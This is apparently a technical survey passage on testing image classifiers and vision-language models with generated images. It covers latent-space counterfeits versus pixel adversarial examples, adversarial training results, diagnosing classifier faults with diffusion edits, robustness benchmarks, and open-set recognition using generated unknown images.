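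The results show which features a classifier relies on. Fading the vertical stroke of one 5 was enough to make a digit network classify it as a 3. The search needed larger changes to fool that network, which was 98.7% accurate, than to fool a simpler classifier that was 90.5% accurate.

The formula compares two predictions and does not include the true label. In a test with photographs of churches and towers, Zhao and colleagues describe a church picture in which the search turned a tree into a tower, and the classifier then called the picture a tower. They present this as a natural change, but the classifier's new answer may well be right. Staying close in the latent space offers much weaker protection against changing the correct label than a tight pixel bound does.

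### Which repair follows

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which alters images to fool the classifier during training and trains it to label them correctly. The same procedure works with latent changes. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) compared training on pixel changes with training on latent changes, using about 77,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. They replaced each photograph with the closest image that a StyleGAN could produce, so that every image lay exactly on the generator's manifold. They then trained classifiers in different ways and attacked them with pixel changes of up to 4/255 or latent changes of up to 0.02.

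| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| With pixel changes | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| With latent changes, one step | 80.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| With latent changes, five steps | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| With both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Latent training made the classifier more accurate on unaltered images but left it defenceless against small pixel changes. Pixel training gave some protection against pixel changes but little against latent ones, and it slightly lowered accuracy. Standard adversarial training is therefore the wrong fix for errors found with counterfeits. Neither kind of training is a complete fix, since even the best classifier in the table failed on more than 70% of images under latent attack.

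Latent training also improved accuracy on the original photographs, from 67.2% with ordinary training to 73.9% or 79.2%, depending on the version. However, all the classifiers had learned from StyleGAN's copies, so this does not show that latent training would beat ordinary training if the classifiers learned from the photographs themselves.

In the FONTS experiments, where the manifold was known, latent training improved accuracy most when training images were scarce. The benefit was still substantial on EMNIST but diminished on Fashion-MNIST and photographs of faces, where the generators were poorer. Stutz and colleagues restored the benefit on Fashion-MNIST without a generator, by searching for the shifts, rotations and similar distortions that were hardest for the classifier. Training on ordinary adversarial examples needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the usual accuracy.

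The two kinds compare as follows.

| | Adversarial example | Counterfeit image |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A real image that the classifier gets right | A latent vector, either random or encoded from a real image |
| Permitted change | Any pixel change within a small bound | Any change that the generator can produce, often within a limited latent range |
| Source of the correct label | The original image, since the change is too small to alter it | The seed's label, or the class or prompt given to the generator; people then have to check it |
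| What a failure shows | A tiny change that people ignore can overturn the answer | The classifier mishandles a recognisable variation of the class, provided the image is valid |
| Repair | Training on small pixel changes | Training on latent changes, or on more varied images |

### How well the contrast holds

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, dispute two parts of this contrast but confirm that each kind of training protects mainly against its own kind of change. On MNIST, a classifier trained on latent changes kept 96.8% accuracy under latent attack and 2.1% under pixel attack. A classifier trained on pixel changes kept 15.5% under latent attack and 95.5% under pixel attack.

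But on CIFAR-10, latent training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.8% to 78.9%. A poor generator is a likely cause. Few of the CIFAR-10 GAN's failures passed the human checks by Maryam and colleagues, and training on wrongly labelled images would harm any classifier. Xiao and colleagues report a gain on ImageNet, but nearly all their ImageNet figures are identical to those of Lin and colleagues, so their result should not count as a second confirmation.

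Xiao and colleagues also question whether small changes have to leave the manifold. They limited an attack on CIFAR-10 to the 500 directions in which the training images of a class vary most, with the usual kind of bound on the size of the change. The classifier's accuracy fell to 12%, compared with 22% when they used the 500 directions of least variation. Small changes in directions of natural variation can therefore do at least as much damage as those in directions of little variation. However, researchers estimate that the manifold of such images has only a few dozen dimensions, far fewer than 500, so many of these changes probably left it as well.

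Recent work mostly keeps the distinction. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) explains that attacks made for one classifier often fail on another because they drift off the manifold into patterns that affect only the first. Its method pulls the altered image back towards the manifold while keeping the pixel bound, so the result has features of both counterfeits and adversarial examples. Yuezhang and Wei studied diffusion models that clean an image before a classifier sees it. With the model's random noise held fixed, cleaning shrank a cloud of slightly altered images to about a quarter of its radius. Changes off the manifold shrank most, while those along it largely survived. If that holds generally, such cleaning would do little to help a classifier that fails on counterfeits. But the researchers identify the directions along the manifold by how weakly the model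 counteracts changes in them, so part of this result follows from the definition.

*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) supports the same conclusion in a different task, detecting AI-generated images. It used attacks on one detector to make training examples for another. Examples from latent-space attacks raised the average score from 79.2 to 94.6, while those from pixel-space attacks helped much less. However, the generator's peculiarities are part of what such a detector must learn, but they distract a classifier of animals.

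All these comparisons depend on using a generator as a proxy for a manifold that nobody can observe. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) still does this, with a generator for each class. *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data* (2025) gives conditions under which an imperfect generator's errors run along the manifold and not away from it. Such a generator would produce some kinds of image too often and others too rarely, but each image would still be plausible. This result concerns images generated at random, whereas a guided search deliberately looks for unusual ones.

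A search could therefore find a faint texture that the generator rarely adds and that happens to make the classifier fail. People would see a clear 7 and confirm the label, but the failure would still be closer to an adversarial example than to a gap in what the classifier had learned about 7s. Song and colleagues took images that had fooled one digit network and whose labels people had confirmed, and tested them on five other classifiers, which got between 77% and 95% right. This supports the labels, but it also suggests that most of the errors were peculiar to the first network. If its training digits had lacked some style of handwriting, the other classifiers, which were also trained on MNIST, should have failed more often.

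The risk may be greater for methods that favour small pixel changes, such as HyNeA, the gradient method for diffusion models. HyNeA also alters signals inside the generator, so it could produce images that the unaltered generator never would. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that even an ordinary gradient search in the latent space often produces changes that are hard to see. A tester can check for this by measuring the largest pixel change between the starting image and the failure. If it falls within the usual bound for adversarial examples, the classifier may need training on small pixel changes, even though a generator made the image.

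## Which faults in classifiers have generated images exposed?

Once people have confirmed that a counterfeit still shows the right class, the tester knows that the classifier made an error, but not why. The classifier may have relied on the background, the texture, the pose or some pattern people would never notice, and each of these may need a different repair. Generated images are useful for finding the cause because a tester can change one feature of a picture and keep the rest much the same. Researchers have tested this method on classifiers with faults they had planted themselves.

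### Planted faults

*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* planted eight faults, each in a different ImageNet classifier, by further training on several hundred photographs chosen to teach a false rule. In one set, castles and palaces were labelled "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. The paper then checked that each classifier did well on new photographs that followed the false rule and badly on photographs that broke it.

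To look for the faults, they used BigGAN, a conditional GAN that draws ImageNet classes. Its generator has 18 layers, each of which passes a set of numbers to the next. The program draws a palace that the classifier gets right and then adds a small adjustment to the output of each of the first six layers:

$$o_i = g_i(o_{i-1}) + p_i$$

Here gᵢ is layer i, oᵢ₋₁ is the signal that comes into it, and pᵢ is the adjustment. Small adjustments this early can grow into visible changes in shape, position, texture or colour. All the adjustments start at zero, and the program follows the classifier's gradients, as some latent searches do, to reduce

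$$L = \max_{y \neq t} f_y(x) - f_t(x) + c$$

where f_y(x) is the confidence in class y, t is the wrong class the program is aiming for, and c is a safety margin. Suppose the target is "castle" and c is 0.2. If the confidence is 0.90 for palace and 0.05 for castle, L is 1.05. Once it reaches 0.30 for palace and 0.65 for castle, L is −0.15, and the search stops because L is below zero. The margin rules out images that only just cross the boundary.

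The researchers made 200 tests per classifier, half in each direction, each taking about 48 seconds. They compared each picture before and after the search and counted the tests in which the planted feature had visibly changed as the false rule predicts. For example, a palace's sky might become cloudier as the label changed to "castle". The search had no information about the planted rule.

| Planted rule | Tests that revealed it, first class to second | Tests that revealed it, second class to first |
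|---|---|---|
| Wolf if on snow, husky if on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace if clear sky, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver if sloping down, ballpoint pen if sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug if handle on right, cup if on left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp if strong colours, volcano if weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd if tongue in, golden retriever if tongue out | 25% | 34% |
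| Orange if leaves present, lemon if absent | 69% | 11% |

The method revealed faults involving colour and background far more often than faults involving the direction of a handle or a pen. A fault can be strong even if the method rarely reveals it. The search removed leaves from many oranges but seldom added any to lemons, probably because BigGAN rarely generates lemons with leaves. The classifier may also have learned another feature that happened to occur with the planted one.

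The researchers put the rate for methods based on small pixel changes at 0%. They inferred this from the fact that a change nobody can see cannot make a sky visibly cloudier. The inference is sound, but 0% is an easy baseline to beat. A harder baseline would be how often the sky changes in the same way when the classifier ignores it, because BigGAN may tend to draw castles under darker skies. The researchers also did the counting themselves, knowing which fault to look for.

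In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people judged that about 80% of the method's tests still showed the original class. In Riccio and Tonella's later study, the share was higher for some datasets and lower for others. Tests that no longer show their original class matter less in this experiment than they would in a count of failures, because the evidence is a pattern across 200 tests.

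The results were much harder to interpret for a classifier with no planted fault. The researchers tested EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, on the same pairs of classes. They found at least 200 failures for each pair but could not reduce them to simple rules such as "cloudy means castle". They suspect that classifiers rely mostly on features that people have no names for.

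These failures seemed to differ from ordinary adversarial examples. On tests made for EfficientNet, two classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes got 56% and 53% of the pixel-based tests right, but only 27% and 24% of those made with BigGAN. Lost labels explain part of this difference. If a fifth of the BigGAN tests had lost their labels, dropping them would raise the scores to at most 34% and 30%. The gap was only 10 or 11 points on tests made for another classifier, ResNet-50.

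### Checking a suspected cause

When nobody has planted the fault, a tester has to guess the cause and then check it. The obvious check, asking a generator for pictures with the suspected feature, can be badly misleading because the prompt may change other features too. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier recognised the plate in only 2% of the pictures. The grass may not have been the only cause, because Stable Diffusion's plates were nearly always empty, while the plates in ImageNet usually hold food.

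Vendrow and colleagues used a technique called textual inversion to separate them. It leaves the diffusion model unchanged and learns a new "word", a list of numbers, from the training photographs of a class. Including the word in a prompt makes the model draw objects like those in the photographs. They then generated pictures with the learned word for "plate". The classifier got 90% of the ordinary pictures right, 75% of those in grass and 6% of those showing empty plates.

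As a final check, Vendrow and colleagues photographed a real plate with and without food, both on a table and in the grass. This separated the effect of the food from that of the background and confirmed that the missing food was the main problem. A developer who had trusted the first result would have collected photographs of plates on grass, which would have helped little if those plates also held food.

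In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of comparison. One program writes a caption for a real photograph, and a language model changes one element of the caption, such as the background or an adjective. A diffusion model then edits the photograph to match. In one example, an ImageNet classifier recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but no longer recognised it when the huskies were changed to schnauzers, presumably because schnauzers rarely pull sleds in the training photographs.

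To check whether the editing process itself caused errors, Prabhu and colleagues also rebuilt the photographs without changing the caption. The accuracy of four classifiers stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original on the rebuilt photographs, but fell by 4.2 to 8.0 points on the edited ones. This check doesn't rule out edits that remove the object, though, and people judged that about 5% of the edited pictures no longer fitted their label. Those pictures alone could lower accuracy by about four points, which is as much as the whole drop for the least affected classifier. The overall drop is therefore weaker evidence than individual pairs such as the dog sleds, which anyone can inspect.

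In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) narrow down the cause of a network's failures over several rounds. One network they test controls a simulated car and should not accelerate when another vehicle is less than ten metres ahead in the same lane. They start with images the network handles correctly and use a diffusion model to replace the vehicle in front. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, then compares the failures with the originals and lists the differences. These often involved the vehicle's colour or type, so the next round changed only one or the other. Blue, green and teal vehicles repeatedly caused failures, and trucks appeared in more failures than any other type.

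The follow-up rounds are essential, since a colour could be common among the failures only because the diffusion model generates it often. The tester must change only the colour to learn whether it causes the failures. Mozumder and colleagues also found that adding a dust storm to rover photographs of Mars made a network miss large rocks. The available rover photographs contained no such storms, and photographing one on demand would be impractical.

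### Backgrounds, textures and rare combinations

The best-documented fault is sensitivity to unusual backgrounds. When Prabhu and colleagues edited images, changing the background altered the classifiers' confidence most, followed by changing the medium, such as from a photograph to a sculpture. This ranking is somewhat uncertain, because both kinds of edit were also slightly more likely than average to produce images that no longer matched their labels.

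For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to show objects with new surroundings and surfaces, pairing 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. They kept only pictures that four classifiers all got wrong, then asked people to check these. This left 4,835 pictures, including a bench in a swimming pool that one classifier labelled as swimming trunks. Accuracy on this set was up to 60 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

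That drop is mostly a result of the selection. Before the selection, CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to captions, got about 94% of the pictures right. Pictures with varied backgrounds make up 78% of the final set, mainly because Zhang and colleagues tried so many backgrounds. In the full collection, CLIP made errors slightly more often on pictures with varied textures or materials (about 6%) than on those with varied backgrounds (about 4%).

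Improving a classifier's general accuracy may do less to fix errors caused by lighting than errors caused by backgrounds. Vendrow and colleagues tested many ImageNet classifiers on 23 kinds of change. When one classifier was more accurate than another on ordinary images, much of that advantage carried over to new backgrounds but less of it to new lighting. For changes to the object itself, such as making it red, the amount that carried over was in between.

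These experiments provide little evidence about pose. The planted rules about handles and slopes were the hardest to reveal, and a prompt such as "a plate in the grass" does not specify the angle of view. The shortage of reported pose errors may be due more to the difficulty of changing pose in a generated image than to classifiers' ability to cope with unusual angles.

Many of the clearest errors involve familiar things in rare combinations. The classifier's training images presumably included schnauzers, sleds, benches and swimming pools, but seldom a schnauzer with a sled or a bench with a swimming pool.

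### Snow and cartoons by degrees

Most of these tests only compare images with and without a feature, but snow can range from a few flakes to a blizzard. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) therefore varies 14 features by degrees: six weather or air conditions, such as snow, fog and dust, and eight styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo.

They began with ImageNet-like pictures made by textual inversion. For each combination of class and feature, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that pushes the diffusion model towards, for example, a hen in heavy snow. The adjusted model has the weights

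$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{LoRA}$$

where θ stands for the original weights and s for the severity. At s = 0 the picture is unchanged, and raising s to 2.5 adds more and more snow. The adapter is active only during the last 75% of the denoising steps, so the layout, which forms early, stays similar. With 100 classes and 14 features, Dünkel and colleagues needed 1,400 adapters and about 2,000 hours of computing on graphics cards to train them.

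Strong settings can destroy the object, so a filter runs four similarity checks on each picture. Two compare it with a text description and two with the unchanged picture. The filter drops any picture that fails at least two checks. On hand-labelled images, it caught 88% of those that had lost their class and wrongly dropped 12% of the good ones. A filter that used only the text comparison caught 90% but wrongly dropped 36%. Many of the pictures it dropped were difficult but valid, and removing them made the classifier look better than it was. After filtering, 192,168 pictures remained, and people judged that about 1% did not show their class.

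Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table gives the accuracy of five of them at different severities, averaged over all 14 features.

| Classifier | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87% | 86% | 82% | 77% | 69% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
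| DINOv2-L | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

Accuracy hardly changes up to a severity of 1. Beyond that, the classifiers' accuracies diverge. ResNet-50 and DINOv2-L, one point apart on unchanged pictures, end up 14 points apart. A test with only mild changes would have shown almost none of this difference.

The ranking of classifiers can also change with severity. With the painting style, ViT held up better than the other designs at low severity but worse at high severity. With the cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every severity. A developer therefore can't tell from a single average which classifier to choose for a place with occasional light snow and which for one with blizzards.

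Dünkel and colleagues also recorded the lowest severity at which each picture first caused an error. For snow, these severities were spread over the whole range, as expected if snow gradually covers the object. For cartoons, many first errors occurred at a severity of about 1.5, possibly because ImageNet includes the class "comic book". A classifier that gives this label to a cartoon hen is wrong under the test's rules, but the label isn't absurd, and the classifier may still have detected the hen.

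How a classifier was trained mattered a good deal. DeiT3-B/16 and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same design, but DeiT3, which was trained with a newer recipe, lost 12 points between the lowest and highest severity, while ViT lost 18. Larger classifiers also did better, but Dünkel and colleagues could explain this by the larger models' higher accuracy on ordinary images. They warn that the adapters can introduce changes besides the intended one, which may cause some of the errors.

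In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) compared 50 ways of altering or generating images to test systems that look up similar pictures. Simulated weather and a generation method called SaSPA caused the most failures while keeping the images fairly realistic. GAN-based methods produced some of the least realistic images. But they tested each method at only one strength, and they note that the results may differ at others.

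### Current vision-language models

Vision-language models do not depend on a fixed list of classes, but they have a related weakness. They may answer from what is usually true instead of from the picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this with altered images of familiar things, including generated pictures of birds with three legs and shoes with an extra stripe. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their counts were right only 17% of the time overall and 1% of the time for three-legged birds. About 76% of their answers on the altered images were the usual number.

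Vo and colleagues then removed the background but kept the altered object, which raised accuracy by 21 points. Like the plates, this is a controlled change, and it suggests that the background helped to trigger the memorised answer. Most answers were still wrong, so the background does not explain all the errors.

Newer models do much better on this test. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) reported a score of 60% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the best model in the 2025 study had scored 20%. The comparison is rough because the newer score appears to include yes-or-no questions as well as counting. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 70% to 90% on four other tests with generated or edited images.

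Lan and colleagues built a harder test, in which a language model writes the specifications, image generators make and edit the pictures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash answers the questions. The program keeps only the questions Gemini gets wrong, and people check those. "Context" questions involve an unexpected object, such as a toaster in place of a laboratory microscope. "Texture" questions involve strange materials, such as a furry mug, and "attribute" questions involve unusual counts, such as a chair with five legs. "Language" questions are about something the picture doesn't show, such as the contents of a closed box, and the right answer is "unknown".

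| Model | Context | Texture | Attribute | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 40% | 17% | 58% | 31.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7% | 52% | 17% | 17% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3% | 46% | 14% | 29% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 52% | 26% | 11% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 28% | 20% | 23% | 18.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 4% | 28% | 16% | 23% | 17.8% |

These scores are far lower than the models' accuracy on unusual pictures in general, because the selection removed everything Gemini could answer. The scoring is also strict, since a context or texture case counts as correct only if the model correctly answers four yes-or-no questions, two about the original picture and two about the edited one. A model that got each question right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 41% of the cases.

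Even so, strict scoring does not explain the context results. The six models averaged 4%, below the roughly 6% of cases that random guessing would pass, so they must have made consistent errors instead of merely being unsure. The selection affected Gemini most directly, but the other five models were not used in it and also did badly, so many of the weaknesses are shared.

Gemini passed 52% of the texture cases, although the program was supposed to keep only questions that Gemini had answered wrongly. Its answers may have varied between runs, or the human reviewers' corrections to questions and pictures may have made some cases easier. Lan and colleagues also edited 20 real photographs in the same way as the attribute pictures, and Gemini got six right (30%). This is close to its 26% on the generated pictures, but with only 20 photographs the true rate could be between about 15% and 52%.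 The tests date from July 2026, and newer models may well score higher.

### What retraining achieved

Zhang and colleagues further trained a small classifier, ResNet-18, on generated pictures with varied backgrounds, textures and materials. Its accuracy on their difficult test set rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. On ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs with deliberately varied settings, it rose from 21.5% to 26.1%. But further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs alone raised the ObjectNet score to 24.8%, so the generated pictures added only about 1.3 points. The classifiers used to select the generated pictures had also labelled them correctly, so the experiment did not test retraining on failures.

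Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on an equal mixture of images they had generated and ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R, a test set of artistic renditions, but fell from 80.2% to 78.1% on ImageNet itself. They had taken most of their styles from ImageNet-R, so the result is good evidence that generated images can reduce a known weakness, but not that they make a classifier more reliable in general.

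Training a classifier to handle one kind of change seems to help little with another. Zhang and colleagues tested four classifiers whose training included distorted or restyled images. All four handled blur, noise and similar damage better than an ordinary classifier, but they scored only 8.8% to 10.1% on the difficult generated pictures, while the ordinary one scored 10.2%.

Lan and colleagues tried to repair vision-language models in two ways that need no retraining. The first compares the model's answers for the original image and a distorted copy, and the second adds markers to regions of the image. Each helped Qwen 3.5 on one kind of question but hurt it on the others, and its average fell from 23.0% to 19.5% with the first and 16.8% with the second.

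## Can a classifier tell that an image belongs to none of its classes?

A digit classifier given an image of the letter K should not label it as a digit. Open-set recognition is the task of labeling images from known classes and rejecting all others. The simplest approach is a confidence threshold. The program accepts the classifier's label if its confidence is above, for example, 0.8, and otherwise outputs "unknown". This often fails because classifiers can assign very high confidence to images of unknown classes.

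A generative model can supply examples of "unknown" images for training the classifier. The most useful ones look much like the training images but show none of the known classes, such as a few pen strokes that resemble a digit but don't form one.

### How rejection is scored

A rejection method scores every image for how unusual it is. With a confidence threshold, low confidence counts as unusual. AUROC is the probability that a random unknown image is scored as more unusual than a random known one. Suppose a digit classifier's highest confidence is 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 on three digits, and 0.70 and 0.40 on two letters. The letter has the lower confidence in five of the six digit-letter pairs, all except the 0.70 letter with the 0.60 digit. The AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

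FPR95 is the share of unknown images that a classifier accepts at a single threshold, the one at which it accepts 95% of known images. A lower FPR95 is better. If a test uses 100 digits as known images and 200 letters as unknown ones, and the classifier accepts 50 letters at the threshold where it accepts 95 digits, the FPR95 is 25%.

Neither measure depends on how common unknown images are, which is convenient because developers rarely know this in advance. But their frequency matters a lot in use. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images show unknown classes, and the detector has an FPR95 of 10%, which is very good. It rejects 90 of the unknown images but also 5% of the 9,900 known ones, or 495, so about 85% of its rejections are false alarms.

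### Moving a real image out of every class

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, generate unknowns by starting from real images. They train an ordinary classifier on K known classes, and a GAN with an added encoder on the same images. For each real image x, the program then looks for the vector

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \|z - E(x)\|^2 + \log\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{C_i(G(z))}\right)$$

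where E is the encoder, G is the generator and C_i is the classifier's raw score for class i. The squared distance keeps the new image close to the original, and the logarithm pushes down the scores of all the known classes.

The 1 in the logarithm is e⁰, because the unknown class has a fixed score of 0. Softmax then gives the unknown class a probability of 1/(1 + Σe^C), and the logarithm is the negative log of this probability. With two known classes and scores of 3 and 0, the sum is 20.1 + 1, so the unknown class gets 1/22.1, or 4.5%. If the search lowers both scores to −3, the sum is 0.1 and the unknown class gets 91%. The logarithm falls from 3.09 to 0.09, so the move is worthwhile as long as the squared distance in the latent space is less than 3.

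Fixing the unknown class's score at 0 also corrects a weakness of ordinary softmax, which gave the same confidences for scores of 4, 1 and 0 as for −6, −9 and −10 in the earlier example. The unknown class now gets a probability of 1.7% with the higher scores and 99.7% with the lower ones.

Neal and colleagues generated 6,400 images this way and labelled them as class K+1. They then trained a new classifier on the real and generated images, starting from the weights of the old one. To score a test image, they subtracted the highest probability of any known class from the probability of class K+1.

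Bendale and Boult objected to an extra class because nobody can train on every possible unknown object. Neal and colleagues hope to avoid this problem by generating images just outside the known classes. If the classifier learns where a class ends, it may also reject objects much further away. The extra class is still in use. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) describes an object detector that learns one additional label for everything unfamiliar from outliers generated by Stable Diffusion.

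#### Results on real unknown classes

Neal and colleagues used generated unknowns only for training and tested on real images from held-out classes. For each of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, they randomly chose six of the ten classes as known, held out the other four, and averaged the results over five such splits. A high score therefore means that what the classifier learned from artificial unknowns carried over to real ones.

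The table compares AUROC for Neal and colleagues' method and three others. Bendale and Boult's OpenMax uses no generated images and measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of each class. G-OpenMax adds generated mixtures of known classes. Neal and colleagues built their own version, which blends the latent vectors of two real images and keeps the result if the classifier's confidence is below 0.5.

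| Data | Confidence threshold | OpenMax | G-OpenMax (their version) | Neal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.675 | 0.699 |
| TinyImageNet, 20 known classes and 180 unknown | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.580 | 0.586 |

The new method has the highest score in every row and does not reduce accuracy on the known classes. But the gains are small, and on CIFAR-10 OpenMax scores within 0.004 of it without using generated images. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, every method is only slightly better than guessing.

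G-OpenMax helped with digits but not with CIFAR-10. Neal and colleagues suggest that a blend of two digits often looks like a plausible unknown symbol, while a blend of two animals rarely looks like another kind of animal.

### Better training did more

The confidence threshold in that comparison relied on a classifier that was not very accurate. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. They therefore improved the ordinary training with more epochs, more varied distortions of the training images, and slightly softened labels. They also retrained Neal and colleagues' method with similar improvements.

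| Data | Confidence threshold, original | Confidence threshold, better training | Neal and colleagues, better training | Highest raw score, better training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.993 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.899 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.901 | 0.872 | 0.936 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.827 | 0.626 | 0.830 |

On CIFAR-10, better training raised the plain threshold's AUROC by 0.224, about ten times the gain that Neal and colleagues got from generated images. Using the highest raw score instead of the confidence helped further, because softmax removes the overall level of the raw scores.

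The training changes were meant to improve the plain classifier and may suit it better than the GAN method. Even so, these results leave little reason to use the 2018 method in its original form. A later method, ARPL+CS, also trains on generated "confusing samples". With the improved training, it had practically the same average AUROC as the raw score but took much more computation.

### Too easy or too good

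Using generated images as examples of unknown classes also has a problem in principle. Kong and Ramanan (2021) point out in *OpenGAN* that a classifier learns little from poor fakes because they are too easy to reject. But a perfect generator trained on the known classes would produce only images of those classes, and a classifier that learned to reject them would also reject real images of those classes.

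The objection applies most directly to using the GAN's own discriminator to detect unfamiliar images. By the end of ideal training, the best discriminator gives every image 0.5, so it can't tell any of them apart. Kong and Ramanan found that neither the final discriminator nor the one with the lowest training error worked well. A discriminator from earlier in training can work, but there is no way to tell which one from the training alone.

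Kong and Ramanan saved the discriminator at many points during training and chose the one that best separated known images from a set of real outliers. They also trained the GAN on the features that an existing classifier extracts, instead of on pixels. With features, the AUROC was 0.973 on CIFAR-10 and 0.907 on TinyImageNet. These scores are higher than Vaze and colleagues' scores, but the networks differed. Vaze and colleagues also object that choosing the discriminator with real outliers gives the method extra information. Kong and Ramanan also appear to have chosen the discriminator and measured its AUROC on the same validation images, which would inflate the scores.

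A fairer experiment used outliers from one collection to choose the discriminator and outliers from another to test it. The known classes were all 200 classes of TinyImageNet. A discriminator that worked on pixels and was chosen with CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of only 0.550 on MNIST digits. When the discriminator worked on features, the AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.999 for every pair of collections. So a few real outliers can be enough to choose a good discriminator even if they differ in kind from the test outliers, at least when the unknown images are as different from the known ones as digits are from photographs.

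### Three ways to steer a diffusion model

Recent methods use diffusion models and try to aim between images that are too easy and images that are too good. Three of them, all from 2025, rely on a quantity called energy, which comes from the same sum as in Neal and colleagues' formula:

$$\text{energy}(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{C_i(x)}$$

Scores of 3 and 0 give an energy of −3.0, and scores of −3 and −3 give 2.3. High energy means that no known class has a high score, so the image is probably unfamiliar.

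#### BOOD: crossing the nearest boundary

*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from training images that lie close to the boundary between two classes. To find them, it first trains an encoder whose features are compatible with the numbers that Stable Diffusion uses to represent class names. It then moves each image's features in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and counts the steps until the predicted label changes. It keeps the 5% of images that need the fewest steps and moves their features across the boundary and two steps further. The resulting features replace the class name in the prompt, and Stable Diffusion generates an image from them.

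Liao and colleagues made 100,000 pictures in this way, 1,000 per class. They then trained a classifier to name the known classes and at the same time to tell real training images from generated ones by their energy.

When the known classes were the 100 in CIFAR-100, the FPR95 averaged 10.67% over five sets of real unknown images. It was 40.31% for DreamOOD, an earlier diffusion method that samples from rarely occupied regions of the feature space, and about 80% for a plain confidence threshold. On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, the FPR95 fell less, from 38.76% with DreamOOD to 35.37%.

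Moving an image's features from one known class towards another can produce an image that belongs to neither, but if the features go far enough, the image will show the other class. Liao and colleagues recognise this risk, and two extra steps worked better than fewer or more.

One of their experiments shows how serious Kong and Ramanan's objection can be. They generated images from the selected features without moving the features across the boundary, so the images should mostly have shown known classes, but they still trained the detector to treat these images as unknown. The FPR95 rose to 99.61% and the AUROC fell to 0.078, which means the detector rated known images as more unusual than unknown ones about 92% of the time.

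#### SynOOD: repainting a photograph without its subject

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes SynOOD, a method that starts from real ImageNet photographs. A vision-language model lists what a photograph contains besides its main subject, which for a panda might be bamboo, leaves, a railing and a tourist. A diffusion model made for filling in parts of pictures then repaints the photograph with this list as its prompt. The diffusion model gets no mask marking the panda, so it can change any part of the photograph, but a moderate strength setting preserves much of the original layout and style.

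After each repainting, a separate classifier calculates the energy of the new picture, and the program uses its gradient to adjust the starting noise. Three rounds are usually enough to replace the panda with its surroundings. In other examples, lipsticks became flowers in the same setting.

For their main results, Li, Jiang and colleagues used 50,000 of these pictures to adjust the caption-matching model CLIP. Their detector compares an image with the names of the known classes and with thousands of other words, and rejects it if the other words fit too well. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known, its average FPR95 was 14.27%, about three points lower than the best competing method's 17.51%. NegLabel, the same kind of detector without the generated pictures, had 25.40%.

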